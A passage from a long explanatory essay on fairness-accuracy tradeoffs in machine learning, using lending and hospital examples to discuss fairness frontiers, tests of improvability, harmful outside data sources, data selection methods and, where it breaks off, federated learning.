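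Suppose the lender finds a second variable that is right 90% of the time for both groups, and whose mistakes are independent of the first signal's. A group-blind model that follows the new variable errs on 10% of each group. Combining it with the first signal does not reduce either group's error, because when the two disagree, the new variable is more likely to be right about a Red applicant, and each is equally likely to be right about a Blue applicant. The frontier therefore shrinks to a single point, and there is no longer a tradeoff.

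| Model | Blue error | Red error | Gap | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind, always follows the signal | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 20% |
| Group-blind, follows it half the time | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 35% |
| Group-blind, ignores it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Group-aware, follows it for all of Red and half of Blue | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Group-blind, with the new variable | 10% | 10% | 0 | 10% |

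### Demographic parity and equalized odds have different costs

The model that follows the original signal approves half of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity with no increase in error. It fails equalized odds because its true-positive rate is 90% for Blue and 70% for Red, and its false-positive rate is 10% for Blue and 30% for Red. A group-aware model can satisfy equalized odds by making Blue's rates match Red's, which raises the average error from 20% to 30%. A group-blind model can do so only by ignoring the signal, which raises the average error to 50%.

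The losses of accuracy are reversed when the variables are excellent but the groups repay at different rates. In the lender's original population, where 75% of group A and 60% of group B would repay, a perfect model satisfies equalized odds but would have to make mistakes on purpose to satisfy demographic parity. It would make the fewest mistakes by approving 30 defaulters from group B, which raises that group's approval rate from 60% to 75% and the overall error from zero to 3%. In general, the smallest possible increase in a perfect model's error is the smaller group's share of the population multiplied by the difference in repayment rates, here 0.2 × 15 points.

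| Increase in average error | 90/70 signal, equal repayment rates | Perfect model, repayment rates of 75% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | None | 3 points |
| Equalized odds, group-aware model | 10 points | None |
| Equalized odds, group-blind model | 30 points | None |

*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) splits a parity violation into a part that comes from the model alone and a part that is also present in the true outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, 90% of one group and 10% of another group of equal size are qualified for a job. A perfect model's parity violation then comes entirely from the true outcomes. Under the formula above, this model would have to misclassify 0.5 × 80% = 40% of candidates to satisfy demographic parity.

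Real models fall between these extremes. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The cost of fairness in binary classification*, asked what accuracy is attainable at a given level of fairness. The analysis in an earlier version, *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017), implies a simple decision rule for demographic parity. Write η(x) for the probability that an applicant with variables x will repay, a(x) for the probability that such an applicant belongs to group A, and π for group A's share of all applicants. The most accurate model for a given parity gap approves an applicant if:

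η(x) > c + λ(a(x) − π)

Here c is the ordinary threshold, which is 0.5 if both kinds of mistake count equally, and λ controls how strongly the lender pursues parity. If group A has the higher approval rate, λ is positive, so applicants whose files resemble group A's face a higher threshold and other applicants face a lower one.

How much accuracy the lender loses depends on which applicants' decisions change. Rejecting an applicant with a 52% chance of repaying, instead of approving them, raises the expected number of errors by 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. For an applicant with a 95% chance, the increase is 0.90. Parity therefore reduces accuracy only slightly if the lender can reach it by changing decisions about borderline applicants, but substantially if the variables that best predict repayment also predict group membership. Menon and Williamson describe this as the alignment between the probabilities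 of repayment and the probabilities of group membership. They derive a similar rule for equality of opportunity, the half of equalized odds that requires equal true-positive rates.

When a model predicts an amount instead of a yes or no, demographic parity requires the predictions to have the same distribution in both groups. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general method for finding the best such predictor. For squared error, the best predictor ranks each person within their own group and assigns the average of the two groups' original predictions at that rank, weighted by group size. Suppose the predicted repayment at the 70th percentile is $7,000 in group A and $6,000 in group B. If group A makes up 80% of applicants and group B 20%, applicants at that percentile in both groups receive a prediction of $6,800. The mean squared error there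 rises by 0.8 × 0.2 × 1,000² = 160,000, equivalent to a typical error of $400. Doubling the gap between the two groups' predictions would quadruple the increase. Using this predictor requires knowing each person's group.

### What limited data add to the cost

The frontier assumes that the lender knows the population exactly. With a limited sample, the lender will usually miss the point on the frontier that it was aiming for. Fallah and colleagues study this problem for a single linear model that serves both groups. The lender gives weight λ to Red's error and 1 − λ to Blue's (a different λ from the one above), and wants the model that minimises:

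λ · err(Red) + (1 − λ) · err(Blue)

Estimation mistakes can only raise this weighted total, but they can move the two group errors in opposite directions by much larger amounts. Suppose the outcome rises by 1 for each unit of some variable in Red and by 3 in Blue. The variable's mean square is 1 in both groups, the noise is equal, and λ = 0.5. The best shared slope is 2, which adds (2 − 1)² = 1 to Red's squared error and (3 − 2)² = 1 to Blue's. If the lender estimates a slope of 2.1 from its sample, the additions become 1.21 for Red and 0.81 for Blue. The average rises by 0.01, but the errors of two groups that the lender meant to treat equally now differ by 0.40.

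Another sample might have given 1.9 and favoured Red. If the lender already knows how the variables are distributed in each group, these gains and losses cancel on average over many samples. The remaining increase in error is larger for the group whose variables are more spread out, because a mistake in a slope matters more for people with extreme values. If the spread is the same, the average increase is the same for both groups, even if one supplied far fewer records. This would not necessarily hold for a flexible model that learns separate patterns for each group, since it depends more on each group's own records.

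Fallah and colleagues also derive a rule for dividing a fixed sampling budget when every record costs the same:

n_Red / n_Blue ≈ λ/(1 − λ) × σ_Red/σ_Blue × spread_Red/spread_Blue

The σ terms are the standard deviations of the noise, and the last ratio compares how widely the groups' variables are spread. Suppose the lender can collect 9,000 records, the variables are equally spread, and the standard deviation of Red's noise is twice that of Blue's. If the lender weights the groups equally, it should collect 6,000 records from Red and 3,000 from Blue. If it gives Red a weight of only 0.2, perhaps because Red is a fifth of the population, it should collect 3,000 from Red and 6,000 from Blue. The rule resembles Neyman allocation, a survey sampling method that takes more records from groups that are large or whose outcomes vary widely.

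The rule applies when the lender knows the distribution of the variables, for instance from a large file of applications, and lacks only repayment records. Otherwise there is a second source of error, which grows with the difference between the groups' best models. If this difference is large, the lender should collect more equal numbers from the two groups. The lender also has to estimate the noise before it can apply the rule, and an estimate from a small pilot may be unreliable, since Rolf and colleagues got unstable results from pilot samples of book reviews.

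### Testing whether a model lies on the frontier

A challenger who proposes a less discriminatory model in a disparate-impact case is in effect arguing that the existing model is not on the frontier. The alternative may look better by chance, because any comparison uses a limited sample. Two papers from 2024 provide statistical tests for this.

Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, estimate the boundary of the feasible set. For each combination of variables, they estimate the loss to each group from approval and from rejection, and use these estimates to calculate the best attainable value of every weighted combination of the group errors. Together, these values trace the boundary. They also consider all the error pairs that would improve on the existing model, whether or not any model can achieve them. If the existing model is on the frontier,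 a straight line can separate these pairs from the feasible set. If no line can, some attainable model improves on the existing one. They test whether the estimated overlap between these pairs and the feasible set is too large for sampling error to explain.

The same estimates can show whether inputs are group-balanced. Liu and Molinari estimate the error pair for each group's best model and test whether the group with the lower error changes from one model to the other. It does in the address-change example, but with the 90/70 signal Blue has the lower error under both models. Liang and colleagues show that group balance also affects whether withholding the sensitive attribute makes every point on the frontier worse.

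Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, do not estimate the frontier. They search for a better model and test it on fresh records:

1. Divide the records at random into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate model, by any suitable method.
3. Use the second part to test whether the candidate is more accurate for both groups and has a narrower gap. All three improvements must be statistically significant.
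4. Repeat with new random divisions and take the median p-value. For a test at the 5% level, conclude that the existing model can be improved only if the median is below 2.5%.

The repetition makes it harder for an analyst to keep dividing the data until one lucky split gives the desired answer. Unlike Liu and Molinari's estimate of the frontier, the method also works when the alternatives must obey a practical limit, such as a fixed number of places. Its weakness is that the search may miss a better model that exists.

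Auerbach and colleagues applied their test to a hospital's commercial algorithm, using records of 43,202 White and 5,582 Black patients. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled the top 3% in a programme for people with complex needs. The researchers measured accuracy by the average number of active chronic conditions enrolled patients had in the following year, with a higher number meaning that the programme reached sicker people. In the first of seven random divisions of the data, this average was 6.33 for Black patients and 5.14 for White patients. A candidate model that enrolled the same share of patients raised the averages to 7.44 for Black patients and 7.35 for White patients, narrowing the gap from 1.19 to 0.09. Neither model used race as an input.

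The median p-value over the seven divisions was 0.0001. The researchers then tested for larger improvements and found that the hospital could have cut the disparity by 64% without losing accuracy for either group, because its existing algorithm was well inside the frontier.

### How large the cost is in practice

Even a model on the frontier may lose little accuracy by moving along it. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied four programmes that could help only a limited number of people or projects:

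| Setting | Number selected | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health outreach to people at risk of jail in Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people | Race and ethnicity |
| Support for students at risk of dropping out in San Salvador | 10,000 students | Over-age students and others |
| Help for school crowdfunding projects likely to miss their target | 1,000 projects | Poorer schools and others |
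| Housing inspections in San Jose, California | As many as staffing allowed | Higher- and lower-income neighbourhoods |

They measured accuracy by precision, the share of those selected who turned out to have the problem. They measured fairness by recall (the true-positive rate), the share of people with the problem whom the programme selects. To equalise recall across groups, they set a different score threshold for each group while keeping the total number of places fixed. They chose the thresholds on earlier data and tested them on later data.

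Before the adjustment, recall was substantially higher for one group in every setting. In the jail programme, it was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people, depending on the year. The adjustment brought the ratio of recall between groups close to one. Precision changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any of the four settings, and none of the changes was statistically significant. In an initial experiment with many models for the jail programme, precision fell by an average of 0.06 points.

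Menon and Williamson's analysis suggests why accuracy fell so little. When places are scarce, changing the thresholds mainly swaps people near the cut-off. Suppose a programme with 500 places takes 50 from people with a 52% risk and gives them to people with a 49% risk. On average, it would reach 1.5 fewer people with the problem, so its precision would fall by 0.3 percentage points. If the groups' risks near the cut-off were 80% and 30%, the same change would lower precision by 5 percentage points.

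The four studies are good evidence that programmes of this kind can equalise recall with little loss of accuracy, but they do not show that lenders can achieve fairness with so little loss. The researchers used group-specific thresholds, which Regulation B forbids in American credit. They also equalised only the true-positive rate, so the false-positive rates and the group errors can still differ. The 90/70 example shows how much accuracy a group-blind model with a weak variable can lose when it is made to treat groups equally.

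Other reports of small trade-offs add limited support. Ghani (2022) presented a "policy menu" in slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, in which either an equal or an equitable design had an additional cost of 2%. Ghani is one of the three researchers, so this is not an independent replication. *Can We Obtain Fairness For Free?* reports that developers can often make a trained model fairer without the performance loss they expect. Like the hospital study, this suggests that some developers stop before reaching the frontier. Such cases do not show how much accuracy developers must give up for more fairness once they reach it.

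### When biased outcomes make fairness look expensive

All these measurements depend on the recorded outcomes being correct. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 members of group B with identical files repay, but the lender records only 45 as repayers. If a fairness rule makes the lender approve all 100 instead of rejecting them, its measured error for them rises from 45% to 55%, even though its true error falls from 60% to 40%.

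The hospital case has a similar problem, even if its records are accurate. The original algorithm predicted the cost of a patient's care, which was a poor measure of how much care the patient needed. When Auerbach and colleagues redefined accuracy as the expected cost of the enrolled patients, while still measuring fairness by health conditions, their test no longer showed that the hospital could improve on its algorithm. A hospital could therefore have defended the algorithm if it wanted to find expensive patients, but not if it wanted to find sick ones.

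Bias in the recorded outcomes explains some apparent trade-offs but not all. In the 90/70 example, every outcome is recorded correctly, and the loss of accuracy comes entirely from a signal that works less well for Red. To show that biased outcomes explain a particular trade-off, a critic needs a better measure of the outcome, such as the researchers' count of chronic conditions. A difference between groups in recorded outcomes is not enough, because it could also reflect a real difference in repayment or illness.

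### The objection to levelling down

In the 90/70 example, the group-aware lender closes the gap by tossing a coin for half its Blue applicants. This raises Blue's error from 10% to 30%, and Red's stays at 30%. The group-blind lender does worse because it equalizes the groups by making predictions useless for both. Philosophers call equalizing in this way "levelling down". The objection is that a change that harms some people and benefits nobody should not count as an improvement in fairness.

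The objection applies specifically to group-skewed inputs, because only their frontier includes points where predictions could be more accurate for both groups. Liang and colleagues suggest that excluding test scores from university admissions is arguably a real example. The scores help predict college grades in every group they consider, but more accurately in some groups than in others. A university that ignores the scores may narrow the gap in errors by making more mistakes in every group.

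Liang and colleagues take no position on whether such a choice is ever right. They keep these points on the frontier partly because some people prefer them. They cite a 2007 experiment on dividing money in which 31% of subjects had preferences that could lead them to choose a more equal division even when everyone received less. The experiment shows that the preference exists, but it only weakly supports imposing it on patients or borrowers, who bear the mistakes and have not agreed to them.

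A better argument for requiring equal errors is that it gives the lender a stronger reason to buy better data. Without the requirement, the new variable reduces the lender's average error from 20% to 10%. If the lender must equalise errors with a group-aware model, the variable reduces average error from 30% to 10%, which is twice the improvement. The argument works only if such a variable exists and the lender can afford it. Until the lender has the variable, the requirement makes decisions worse for Blue applicants.

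Minimax training aims to minimise the error of the worst-off group. Requiring this would not force the lender to harm Blue, because Red's error cannot fall below 30% with the original signal, and the lender can meet the requirement while leaving Blue's error at 10%. But the lender would also meet it if Blue's error rose to 30%, so the rule needs a second condition, such as choosing the model with the lowest average error among those that do equally well for the worst-off group.

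A loss to the better-served group is not always levelling down. In the jail programme, equalising recall meant reaching a smaller share of the white people at risk, but their places went to other people who also needed help. The programme had a fixed number of places, so it could not serve more of one group without serving fewer of another. A lender that makes its predictions worse for Blue applicants has no such limit, and the extra mistakes do not help Red applicants.

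## Which outside data to add, and when it does harm

A lender that has used all its own records must look for better data at other institutions, whose customers may differ from its own. Outside records can raise or lower a group's error, so the lender must choose its sources carefully.

### The choice and its two effects

Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, write the choice as an optimisation problem. A developer has its own training set D, a target group whose accuracy it wants to improve, and n candidate sources with datasets D₁ to Dₙ. For each source, zᵢ is 1 if the developer adds its records and 0 if not. The aim is to choose the values of z so that a model trained on the combined data

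D ∪ {Dᵢ : zᵢ = 1}

has the highest accuracy on test records of the target group, which come from the developer's own population. Eleven candidates allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations. A developer who cannot try them all can add one source at a time, each time taking the one that improves accuracy most.

Adding a source makes an estimate less noisy but can also bias it. Suppose 60% of group B applicants with a certain kind of file repay, and the lender estimates this rate from 100 of its own records. Another bank offers 300 records of applicants with the same kind of file, but its customers may repay at a different rate. Such a difference between the population behind the training data and the one the model will serve is called a distribution shift. The table gives the typical error of the lender's estimate (the square root of its mean squared error).

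| Records behind the estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|
| The lender's 100 | 4.9 points |
| Those plus 300 from a bank where 58% repay | 2.9 points |
| Those plus 300 from a bank where 50% repay | 7.9 points |
| The same 400, with a total weight of 18% on the second bank's records | 4.4 points |

Simple pooling helps only if the two repayment rates differ by less than about 5.6 points. If the lender had 1,000 records of its own, the limit would be about 3.2 points, because its own estimate would be less noisy. Institutions with few records therefore gain the most from outside data. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) reports this pattern across three institutions. Pooling their records improved only modestly on models that used one institution's complete data, and it helped most clearly where local data were limited.

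The last row of the table shows that a source can be harmful when pooled but slightly helpful when it gets less weight. The best weight depends on the size of the shift, which the lender has to estimate.

### Negative data externalities

Rolf, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Striving for data-model efficiency*, call the harmful case a negative data externality. Let R(g; n₁, …, n_k) be the expected error of group g when a fixed training procedure uses n₁ records from source 1, n₂ from source 2, and so on. A negative data externality exists if the same procedure would have a lower error with fewer records:

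R(g; n′₁, …, n′_k) < R(g; n₁, …, n_k), where n′ᵢ ≤ nᵢ for every source

The expected error is an average over random draws of the records, so one unlucky sample does not count as harm. In the lender's example, the error is lower with 100 of the lender's records alone than with 100 of the lender's records and 300 from the bank with a 50% repayment rate. The learning curve for group error cannot represent this increase, because none of its terms rises as the number of records grows.

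An externality also means that a developer could make better predictions for the group with the existing data. Rolf and colleagues prove that the group's error can fall by at least the size of the externality without increasing error for people outside the group. The developer trains a second model on the smaller set of records and uses it only for this group, keeping the original model for everyone else. This requires knowing each person's group when making a prediction, so an American lender could not do it by race.

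The best remedy depends on why the added data does harm. Suppose the outcome rises with some variable at the same rate in both groups but starts from a different level in each, and the model has only one starting level. Every record from group B then pulls the fitted line away from group A, and the harm grows with the number of records. Letting the model fit a separate level for each group solves the problem. Now suppose both groups follow the same line but outcomes in group B are much noisier. A moderate number of group B records makes predictions for group A worse, while a very large number makes them better. Separate models would lose that benefit, so giving the noisy records less weight is better.

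The researchers also found externalities in real data, though the effects on book reviews were small. They used up to 400,000 reviews of history and fantasy books to predict whether a reader had given five stars. Adding reviews of one genre could worsen predictions for the other, mostly when the model already had plenty of reviews from the genre being predicted. In some cases a moderate number of outside reviews helped but a larger number did harm. They found externalities in online comments too, and adding layers to a neural network sometimes made them larger, so a more flexible model does not reliably remove them.

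### Hospital shortcuts in chest X-rays

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, measured how often adding a second hospital's data does harm. They used four public collections of chest X-rays, with 100,000 to 243,000 images each, and nine yes-or-no labels such as pneumonia. The 12 ordered pairs of starting and added hospitals, combined with the nine labels, made 108 tasks. For each task, they trained one neural network on the starting hospital's data and another of the same type on both hospitals' data, then tested each on images from both hospitals. Their four groups were the patients with and without the disease at each hospital, so the results concern hospitals and not race or sex.

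Worst-group accuracy fell in 47 of the 108 tasks, or 43%. Part of the benefit in the other tasks came from having more images. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the starting hospital's dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of tasks, even though the added images made the training data more like the test data.

The researchers attribute most of the harm to networks using an image's source as a shortcut for predicting disease. In the CheXpert collection 26% of images show edema, against 1.2% in PadChest, so a network that can recognise the source can guess edema more often for CheXpert images. It then makes fewer mistakes on CheXpert patients with edema and PadChest patients without it, but more on CheXpert patients without edema and PadChest patients with it. In 37 of the 47 harmful cases, accuracy rose for the two groups that such a shortcut favours and fell for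 the other two. A network could tell two of the collections from the other two with more than 99% accuracy from a patch of only 8 × 8 pixels.

For most diseases, the harm was greater when the disease was rarer in the added collection than in the original. Adding data from a second hospital almost always improved worst-group accuracy for an enlarged heart but often reduced it for pneumonia, which is harder to detect. Median worst-group accuracy for pneumonia was only 16%, so many of these models already performed very poorly for one of the four groups.

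A developer can break the link between hospital and disease by removing healthy images from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates match. This balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 harmful cases, but the balanced data beat the starting hospital's data alone in only 33 of them. Balancing reduced accuracy in 26 of the 61 tasks where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discards images.

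*Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) describes a similar loss in breast screening. Adding one outside dataset to the local training data made the model worse, and adding two made it worse still. At a fixed threshold, a model trained only on local images detected about 66% of suspicious cases, while the models trained on mixed data detected 53% to 55%. The outside data had an unusually high share of abnormal cases, so a high disease rate does not guarantee that a source is safe to add. A model that associated abnormality with outside images would miss more local cases, although the paper gives distribution shift as the main cause.

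### Scoring sources before adding them

Training a model with each candidate source is slow, and the developer may have to buy the data first. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) looked for a faster and cheaper way to choose a source. They used eICU, a database of American intensive-care records, to predict deaths at the 12 hospitals with more than 2,000 stays each. In most experiments, they trained on 1,500 records from a hospital and tested on 400.

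Their similarity score comes from a second model, which tries to tell the candidate's records from the target hospital's. If s(x) is the estimated probability that record x comes from the candidate, then:

score = average of s(x) over the candidate's records

With equal numbers of records from both hospitals, a score near 0.5 means the model cannot tell the two sets of records apart, and a score near 1 means they differ greatly. A lower score is therefore better.

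The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who dies than to a random patient who survives. They compared models trained at a candidate hospital with models trained at the target hospital. The correlation between the score and the change in AUC was weak, at −0.30, and accounts for about 9% of the variation. Including outcomes in the score made almost no difference, so a hospital can compute the score before it has any outcome data. Differences in racial make-up or death rates did not significantly predict the change in AUC.

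For two target hospitals, they then added data from either the three most similar hospitals or the three least similar. At hospital 199, a logistic regression had an AUC of 0.842 with the hospital's own data alone. The AUC rose to 0.855 with data from the three similar hospitals and fell to 0.826 with data from the three dissimilar ones.

The effects on groups were inconsistent. Adding the similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 58% to 83% at hospital 443 but lowered it from 75% to 50% at hospital 199. Only 42 of hospital 199's 2,529 patients are Black, so a test set of 400 would include about seven, and one patient could change that group's accuracy by 14 points. The score thus has modest support as a guide to overall performance, but the group results are too noisy to show whether it is also a guide to performance for each group.

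A similar source may still add little to what the developer already has. Zhang and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Data quality or data quantity?*, propose a data usefulness coefficient that takes the existing data into account. It predicts what share of the excess error a new source will remove, where excess error is the error beyond that of the best model of the same type. With one existing dataset and one candidate, it is:

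ρ² = correlation²(target − current data, new data − current data)

The coefficient is high if the new data differ from the current data in the same way as the target population does. When there is no shift, it equals n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of current and new records, so a lender with 200 records that adds 600 more removes 75% of its excess error. In one illustration, a developer has data from the whole United States and wants to make predictions for New York City. Data from other American cities may add little to what the national data already contain, even though they look closer to the target.

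The developer can estimate the coefficient from summaries of the variables, without outcome data. This works if the populations differ through many small random changes, because the differences in the variables then indicate how much the relation between variables and outcomes has changed. The assumption would fail for a bank that defines default differently, even if its customers' files looked identical. The coefficient also assumes that the developer gives each source its best weight, so a low value could mean either that a source is useless or that it would do harm if simply pooled with the other data.

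### Choosing sources for one group in intensive care

Tan and colleagues tested whether such guides help particular racial groups. Their study shares two authors and the same 12 eICU hospitals with the 2024 one, so the two are not fully independent. At each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 records, added 1,000 from another hospital and tested the result on 400. In separate runs, they added only one group's records. They repeated the experiments on MIMIC-IV, a database from a Boston hospital, treating elective, emergency and urgent admissions as three sources.

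Some of the harm did not show up in average accuracy. At hospital 458, every added source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all of the sources lowered it for patients whose race was listed as "Other."

The researchers examined three ways of choosing a source for a group:

- the source with the highest share of records from the group
- the source with the most records from the group
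- the source whose records of the group are most similar to the target hospital's, according to the 2024 score

None of these had a statistically significant relation to the change in the group's accuracy with logistic regression or a tree-based model. With a neural network designed for sequences, all three did for Black patients, but not for the other groups.

Other studies also found that raising a group's share of the data does not reliably help. In chest X-rays, Alloula and colleagues found that predictions for patients with support devices did not improve when these patients made up a larger share of the later training data, even though they were less than 20% of the original data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) reports that many unbalanced mixtures of bird photographs gave accuracy at least as high as a perfectly balanced one.

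However, the intensive-care tests could easily have missed a real relation. A group that makes up 5% of a hospital's patients has about 20 members in a test set of 400. If the model predicts correctly for 90% of them, the standard error of its accuracy is 6.7 percentage points, which is larger than most of the changes in the study. The finding is more reliable for white patients, because most of the hospitals have far more of them.

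### Mean discrepancy and recalibration

Group accuracy did follow mean discrepancy, the difference between how often a model predicts an outcome in a group and how often the outcome occurs:

disc(g) = |P(ŷ = 1 | g) − P(y = 1 | g)|

Suppose 10 of a group's 100 patients die and the model predicts 4 deaths. The group's discrepancy, disc(g), is 6%, and the model must be wrong about at least 6 patients. In general, a group's accuracy cannot exceed 1 − disc(g). In the eICU data, a minority group's accuracy tended to rise when an added source reduced the group's discrepancy, so Tan and colleagues recommend adding the source that reduces the discrepancy most.

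This rule has limited use. The correlation is partly arithmetic, because the discrepancy limits the accuracy. A discrepancy of zero doesn't guarantee good predictions either. If 10 patients die and a model predicts 10 deaths but picks the wrong patients, it is wrong about 20 people. To apply the rule, the developer also has to train a model with each source and test it on members of the group whose outcomes are known, and could then compare the accuracies directly.

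Comparing death rates before training would take less work, but Shen and colleagues found that differences in death rates did not predict changes in AUC. The comparison could still be useful, because AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients and can't be used to detect that it predicted too few deaths.

A developer can also reduce the discrepancy by recalibrating the model after training. Tan and colleagues used isotonic regression, which adjusts predicted risks to match observed frequencies without reversing their order. If 30% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the outcome, it raises their predicted risk to 30%. The researchers fitted the adjustment on 200 extra records from the same mixture of sources as the training data. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst choice of source.

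| Source added | Black | Other | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | +4.2 | +6.1 | +2.3 |
| Best, with recalibration | +3.4 | +8.7 | +2.8 |
| Median | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.7 |
| Median, with recalibration | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.2 |
| Worst | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Worst, with recalibration | −5.9 | −13.0 | +1.2 |

The researchers conclude that choosing a good source matters more than recalibration, and that doing both generally works best. For the best sources, the average gain across the three groups was 5.0 points with recalibration and 4.2 without. The researchers also say that recalibration improves the worst cases, but their figures show this only for white patients. For Black and Other patients, it made the worst choices more harmful. A likely reason is that a single adjustment for everybody mainly fits the majority. Patients in the Other group make up 2% to 20% of each hospital's total, so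 200 records would include only 4 to 40 of them.

The gains from the best source are probably too high as well, because the researchers used the same test results to pick the source and to measure its gain. If 11 sources had no real effect, and chance made each measured change vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of them would still appear to raise accuracy by almost 5 points on average.

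The MIMIC-IV experiments add little to these findings because most changes in accuracy were below 1 point and the urgent admissions included only 17 Black patients. The paper's tests of group share and group count also appear to contain an error. Their accuracy changes for Asian patients are the same as those for Black patients in the main results, and the other groups' figures are mismatched in the same way.

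### Choosing individual records

A developer can add selected records from a source instead of all of it. *Fairness Without Harm* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes Fair Influential Sampling, which picks individual records from a large pool. The developer needs a labelled training set and a small validation set with both outcomes and group labels. The records in the pool need no group labels, and the developer pays to obtain outcomes only for those the method shortlists.

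The method predicts how training on one more record would affect the model. Training changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, in small steps. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how fast the loss changes with each parameter. Training on a candidate record c moves the parameters a small distance η against the gradient of that record's prediction loss ℓ. The method estimates how this step would change two losses on the validation set V. One is the prediction loss, and the other is a fairness loss φ, which is a smooth version of a measure such as the gap in approval rates:

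change in prediction loss ≈ −η ∇ℓ(c) · ∇ℓ(V)

change in fairness loss ≈ −η ∇ℓ(c) · ∇φ(V)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Only ∇φ(V) depends on group labels, which belong to people in the validation set.

Suppose a model has two parameters, η = 0.01, ∇ℓ(V) = (1, 1) and ∇φ(V) = (1, −2). A candidate with gradient (2, −1) would lower the prediction loss by 0.01 and the fairness loss by 0.04. A candidate with gradient (1, −2) would lower the fairness loss by 0.05 but raise the prediction loss by 0.01, so the method rejects it.

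The full procedure is:

1. Train a model on the labelled records and note its accuracy on the validation set.
2. Guess each candidate's outcome, because its gradient depends on the outcome. The method chooses the outcome that would change the validation prediction loss least.
3. Estimate both changes for each candidate and discard any candidate that would increase either loss.
4. Take the candidates that reduce the fairness loss most, obtain their true outcomes and recalculate. Replace those that no longer qualify.
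5. Continue training on the selected records. Reject the new model if its validation accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance.
6. Repeat for several rounds.

The researchers compared the method with adding random records from the same pool. The table gives accuracy and the demographic parity gap, averaged over three runs.

| Prediction and groups | Random records: accuracy, parity gap | Fair Influential Sampling: accuracy, parity gap |
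|---|---|---|
| Whether a face looks young, by sex | 76.3%, 15.8 points | 76.3%, 10.4 points |
| High income, by age | 76.5%, 20.9 points | 76.6%, 21.4 points |
| Reoffending, by race | 68.9%, 30.5 points | 69.0%, 29.9 points |

The method clearly helped with the face photographs, although the size of the gain varied a lot between runs. It made almost no difference to the parity gap in the income and reoffending data, which are more like a lender's records. On the income data, a simpler approach did better. The researchers trained a model on random records and then on the validation set itself, with a penalty for unfairness, and it reached 76.2% accuracy and a parity gap of 16.1 points.

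All the candidate records came from the same dataset as the original training records, so the experiments do not show whether the method can choose well among records from other institutions. In principle, it should reject outside records that would make the model's predictions worse, but only if the validation set represents the population the model will serve. If the outcomes in the validation set and the candidate records are wrong in the same way, the method will select records that reinforce the error.

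The validation set can also be too small. It normally had 1,996 photographs in the face experiments but only 247 people in the reoffending data. When the researchers cut the face set to about 400 photographs, accuracy on one face task fell from 68% to 60%, although the parity gap narrowed.

Scoring records one at a time can also lead a developer to add the same information many times, because the highest-scoring records tend to resemble each other, as *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out. The paper lowers a candidate's score if its effect overlaps with that of records already selected.

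For American lenders, the method also raises the unsettled question of whether using race to shape a model's training counts as considering race. The lender would not know the candidates' race but would choose them for their effect on a racial gap.

### A procedure for a lender or hospital

The evidence supports some steps of a practical procedure much better than others.

1. Fit a learning curve to your own data to see whether more records would still reduce the group's error. The evidence supports using the curve for this.
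2. Set aside test records from your own population, with reliable outcomes and group labels, and divide them into one part for choosing a source and another for confirming the choice. This is standard statistics. At 90% accuracy, a group needs about 100 members in each part to bring the standard error down to 3 points.
3. Check how each source defines the outcome, how common the outcome is there, and whether a model can recognise which source a record comes from. The chest X-ray study is good evidence that a large difference in disease rates is dangerous when the source is easy to recognise. It did not test loan records or other tables of data.
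4. If there are too many candidates to try, use the similarity score or the usefulness coefficient to shorten the list. There is modest evidence that the similarity score predicts overall performance, but no reliable evidence that it predicts the error of a small group.
5. Train a model with and without each remaining source, and compare the errors of every group. This step has the strongest support, because the same source often helped one group and harmed another, and no simple rule reliably predicted which. If a source cannot release its records, the developer needs a method of training without moving them.
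6. If a source does harm, try balancing its outcome rate with your own or giving its records less weight. Balancing usually reduced the harm in chest X-rays, but often not enough to make the source worth adding. The case for lower weights rests mainly on theory.
7. Recalibrate the model and measure each group's error again. The evidence for recalibration is mixed, and in intensive care it sometimes made a bad choice of source much worse for minority patients.
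8. Test the final model on the records reserved for confirmation, and keep the model trained on your own data if the improvement disappears. None of the three multi-source studies tested this step, but it guards against choosing a source that only looked good by chance.

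## Training across institutions that keep their own records

Banks and hospitals often cannot release their records because of privacy law, commercial secrecy or the cost of moving them. Two methods let institutions train a model together without sharing the original records. In federated learning they share models, and in data collaboration analysis they share compressed versions of their records. Neither method by itself makes predictions more equal across groups. Researchers have added ways to do this, but these require each institution to know the sensitive attribute of the people in its records.

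### One round of federated learning

In the usual version, federated averaging, one round has four steps:

1. A central server sends the current model to every institution.
2. Each institution trains the model further on its own records.
3. Each institution sends back the new parameters and its number of records.
4. The server averages the parameters, and the average becomes the starting point of the next round.

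Wu, Curtis and Robinson (2024), in *Using Synthetic Data to Mitigate Unfairness and Preserve Privacy*, give the formula for the average. If institution c has n_c of the n records and its training produces parameters θ_c, then:

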